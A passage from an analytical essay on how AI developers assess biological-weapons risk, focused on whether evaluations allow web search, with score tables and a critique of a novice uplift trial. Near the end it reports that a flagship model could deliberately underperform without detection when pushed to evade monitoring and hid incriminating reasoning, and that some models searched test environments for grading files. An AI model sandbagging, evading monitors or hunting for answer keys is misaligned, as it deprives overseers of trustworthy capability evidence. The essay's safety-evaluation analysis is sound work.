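Once OpenAI had settled on High, its biology safeguards no longer depended on how much search raised the agent's scores. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all help with weapons and to avoid detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. The agent responded safely to 87.9% of difficult prompts written by specialists, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini. About one in eight of these prompts therefore still needed another layer of protection.

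That layer consists of two monitoring models. A fast one flags anything related to biology, and a slower one determines whether the user may see the response. They check the user's messages, the agent's final answer and its calls to outside tools, including searches. OpenAI also blocks the agent from visiting certain sites associated with harmful or illegal activity. Unlike a blocklist in a test, which keeps a model from finding the answers, this one limits the product's access to dangerous material.

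The browsing score is still useful when a model's rating is precautionary. OpenAI was also preparing a less restricted version for vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences, which would answer dual-use questions in detail but still refuse to help with weapons. A helpful-only run with browsing is a better guide to what those customers could do than a closed-book run of the public version.

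### gpt-oss, which outsiders can connect to the web

Before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, OpenAI had to consider what others might add to it, because OpenAI can't monitor searches or withdraw a flawed model when people run it on their own computers. Wallace and colleagues built the most dangerous version they thought a skilled, well-funded group could make, and gave it a browser for the biology tests.

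They compared this version with o3, which OpenAI had placed below High, and with other open models, which attackers could already download.

| Tests | Compared with | Result for the worst-case version of gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | o3 | One point higher on tacit knowledge, lower on the rest |
| SecureBio's four tests | o3 | About the same on average |
| SecureBio's four tests | DeepSeek R1 with browsing | About 3 to 5 points higher on average |
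| SecureBio's four tests | DeepSeek R1 without browsing | Higher on average |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | DeepSeek R1 | Slightly higher |
| Long-form biorisk questions | DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | The same three models | Significantly higher |

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. They also cite earlier OpenAI work as evidence that browsing substantially improves scores on biology risk tests. That evidence is hard to reconcile with the deep research results, where the reported differences were only a few points.

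The comparison with DeepSeek R1 probably makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival models the same extra training, which could have raised their worst-case scores. For a release decision, this error favors caution. To estimate what an open model could do with a browser, the team also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek's model, but outsiders can't tell how Perplexity adapted the model.

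The similarity to o3 is less reassuring. OpenAI had described the models before ChatGPT agent as already on the cusp of High, and the agent reached High with a small further improvement. Part of that improvement came from better tools for browsing and running code, and outsiders can add similar tools to an open model.

Wallace and colleagues covered some of this risk by testing with a browser. But they describe their tools as basic and acknowledge that more elaborate set-ups have improved results in other studies. Search tools will also keep improving while the model stays available, so a browsing test at release measures the risk only with the search tools that exist at the time.

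The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk to be small, but they warn against considering only the difference from existing models. If five successive open models each score 3 points higher than the last, each increase looks small, but the best available score rises by 15 points.

### What other assessments allow

The company Reflection used the same kind of comparison for Beam, its open model that anyone can download. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam's effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited", which means that the model doesn't materially worsen the threat relative to comparable open models. The rating draws on four knowledge tests from SecureBio, in which Beam and 12 other open models answered each question in a single turn, without tools.

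| Test | Questions | Beam, closed-book | Experts' reference score | Beam's rank among 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 48.5% | 33% | 8th |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 37.9% | 14% | 8th |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 107 | 52.0% | 21.1% | Joint 3rd |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 61.0% | 31% | 1st |

Beam beat the experts' reference score on every test and still received a Limited rating, because the other open models had high scores too.

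Reflection allowed web search in one biology test, the dual-use design task from ABC-Bench. Beam averaged 27.9% over three attempts at each of ten problems, which put it 11th. When only its best attempt at each problem counted, it scored 51.6% and came fifth. The best-attempt score is more relevant to a user who can try repeatedly and recognise a good result.

Beam and some of the other models also searched their test environments for files about the grading, but found nothing useful. A model without web access can still look for answers, so testers have to check the logs of offline runs too.

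The next table compares search conditions in assessments by three developers, and is too small a sample to describe the whole industry.

| Assessment | Search in the biology tests | Blocked sources | Scores with and without search | Search in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research, 2025 | Yes | OpenAI was still working on blocking | Yes, for most tests | Yes |
| ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Yes | Unspecified, for ProtocolQA | For some tests | Yes, always |
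| gpt-oss, 2025 | Yes, in the worst-case version | protocols.io and others, for ProtocolQA | Yes | If the user adds it |
| Claude Opus 4.6, creative biology trial, 2026 | Yes | Not applicable, as there was no answer key | No | Yes |
| Beam, four knowledge tests, 2026 | No | Not applicable | No | If the user adds it |
| Beam, dual-use design task, 2026 | Yes | None described | No | If the user adds it |

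Anthropic combines several kinds of evidence when it decides how risky a model is. For Claude Opus 4.6, it tested versions from different points in training, including helpful-only ones, and used the highest score. Specialist teams summarised the results, a separate team reviewed and criticised the summary, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the decision. Developers could apply the highest-score rule to search by counting the higher of a model's browsing and closed-book scores towards its rating.

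In July 2026, Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing it with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. It treats Opus 5 as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones. It judged that Opus 5 posed no greater risk than Mythos 5, and so kept the protections it had used for Claude Opus 4.8. Rating a model by comparison can save repeated testing, but the rating is only as informative about search as the earlier model's tests were.

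Risk ratings that rely on a low score are harder to trust for OpenAI's current flagship model. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the model as state of the art at browsing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. It was also less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning.

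OpenAI found these problems mainly in tests that instructed the model to evade its monitors, and it judged that Astra behaved better overall than its predecessor. Still, a low score from a model with these problems is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability being tested, whether or not it could search the web.

### When the product can search but the test can't

A difference in search access between the test and the product matters most when a developer uses a low score to justify weaker safeguards. Suppose a developer requires strict safeguards at a score of 50% or higher. A model that scores 60% without search will get them whether or not the developer also tests it with search, but one that scores 42% without search and 58% with it will get them only if the developer runs the second test. Search can also lower a score, so developers can't assume that testing with search will always give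 the higher estimate of risk.

Leaving browsing out of Beam's knowledge tests is relatively risky because Reflection included web search in the model's training, users can connect it to a search tool, and the company can't add monitoring to copies that other people run. The omission could matter most for World-Class Biology, because some of its questions depend on finding particular publications, and ChatGPT agent outperformed o3 on questions of that kind.

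If search let Beam answer a quarter of the World-Class Biology questions it missed, its score would rise from 37.9% to about 53%, higher than any of the 13 models scored closed-book. The other models would gain from search too, so Beam might still rank eighth. Its assessed risk would then change little under Reflection's standard, but OpenAI's standard uses a fixed 2021 baseline, so every model's higher score would count as greater risk.

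The main argument for closed-book tests is that they make models easier to compare. A single turn without tools puts 13 models on equal terms, and the results don't depend on what the search index contains that day. But models differ in how much they gain from searching, so models with equal closed-book scores may not be equally dangerous once users add a browser. Reflection's design task gave every model the same search engine, which shows that developers can also compare models fairly with search allowed.

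OpenAI left out browsing runs to get cleaner measurements. That reason is convincing for public hacking exercises with published solutions, but much less so for private tests such as the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, whose answers shouldn't be online. With private tests, a model that searches the web may instead reveal the wording of a question to an outside search company. A tester could avoid this by having the model search a stored collection of documents.

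Developers can also argue that precautionary safeguards make the exact score unimportant. OpenAI, for example, put ChatGPT agent's biology safeguards in place without waiting for proof. The best available reply is that SecureBio's findings showed which kinds of help had improved, which a developer needs to know to decide what its monitors should look for.

Beam's human trial can't make up for what its closed-book tests leave out. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a trial in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten could use only Beam, and ten could use only Kimi K3, another open model. Beam's group averaged 0.4 points and Kimi K3's averaged 6.6, but nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. One person earned about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's points, and without that person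 the group would have averaged about 1.1.

Reflection concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial had no group without a model, so it didn't measure uplift. The many zeros suggest that most novices got little usable help in five hours, but ten people are too few to rule out help for a minority. If one novice in four could write a good plan with Beam, about 6% of ten-person groups would still include nobody who could.

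A developer that already treats its models as dangerous in novices' hands as a precaution still has to decide whether they can help experts create new threats, a capability that OpenAI and Anthropic both place at a higher threshold. To find out, it will need to test them with the search tools an expert would use.
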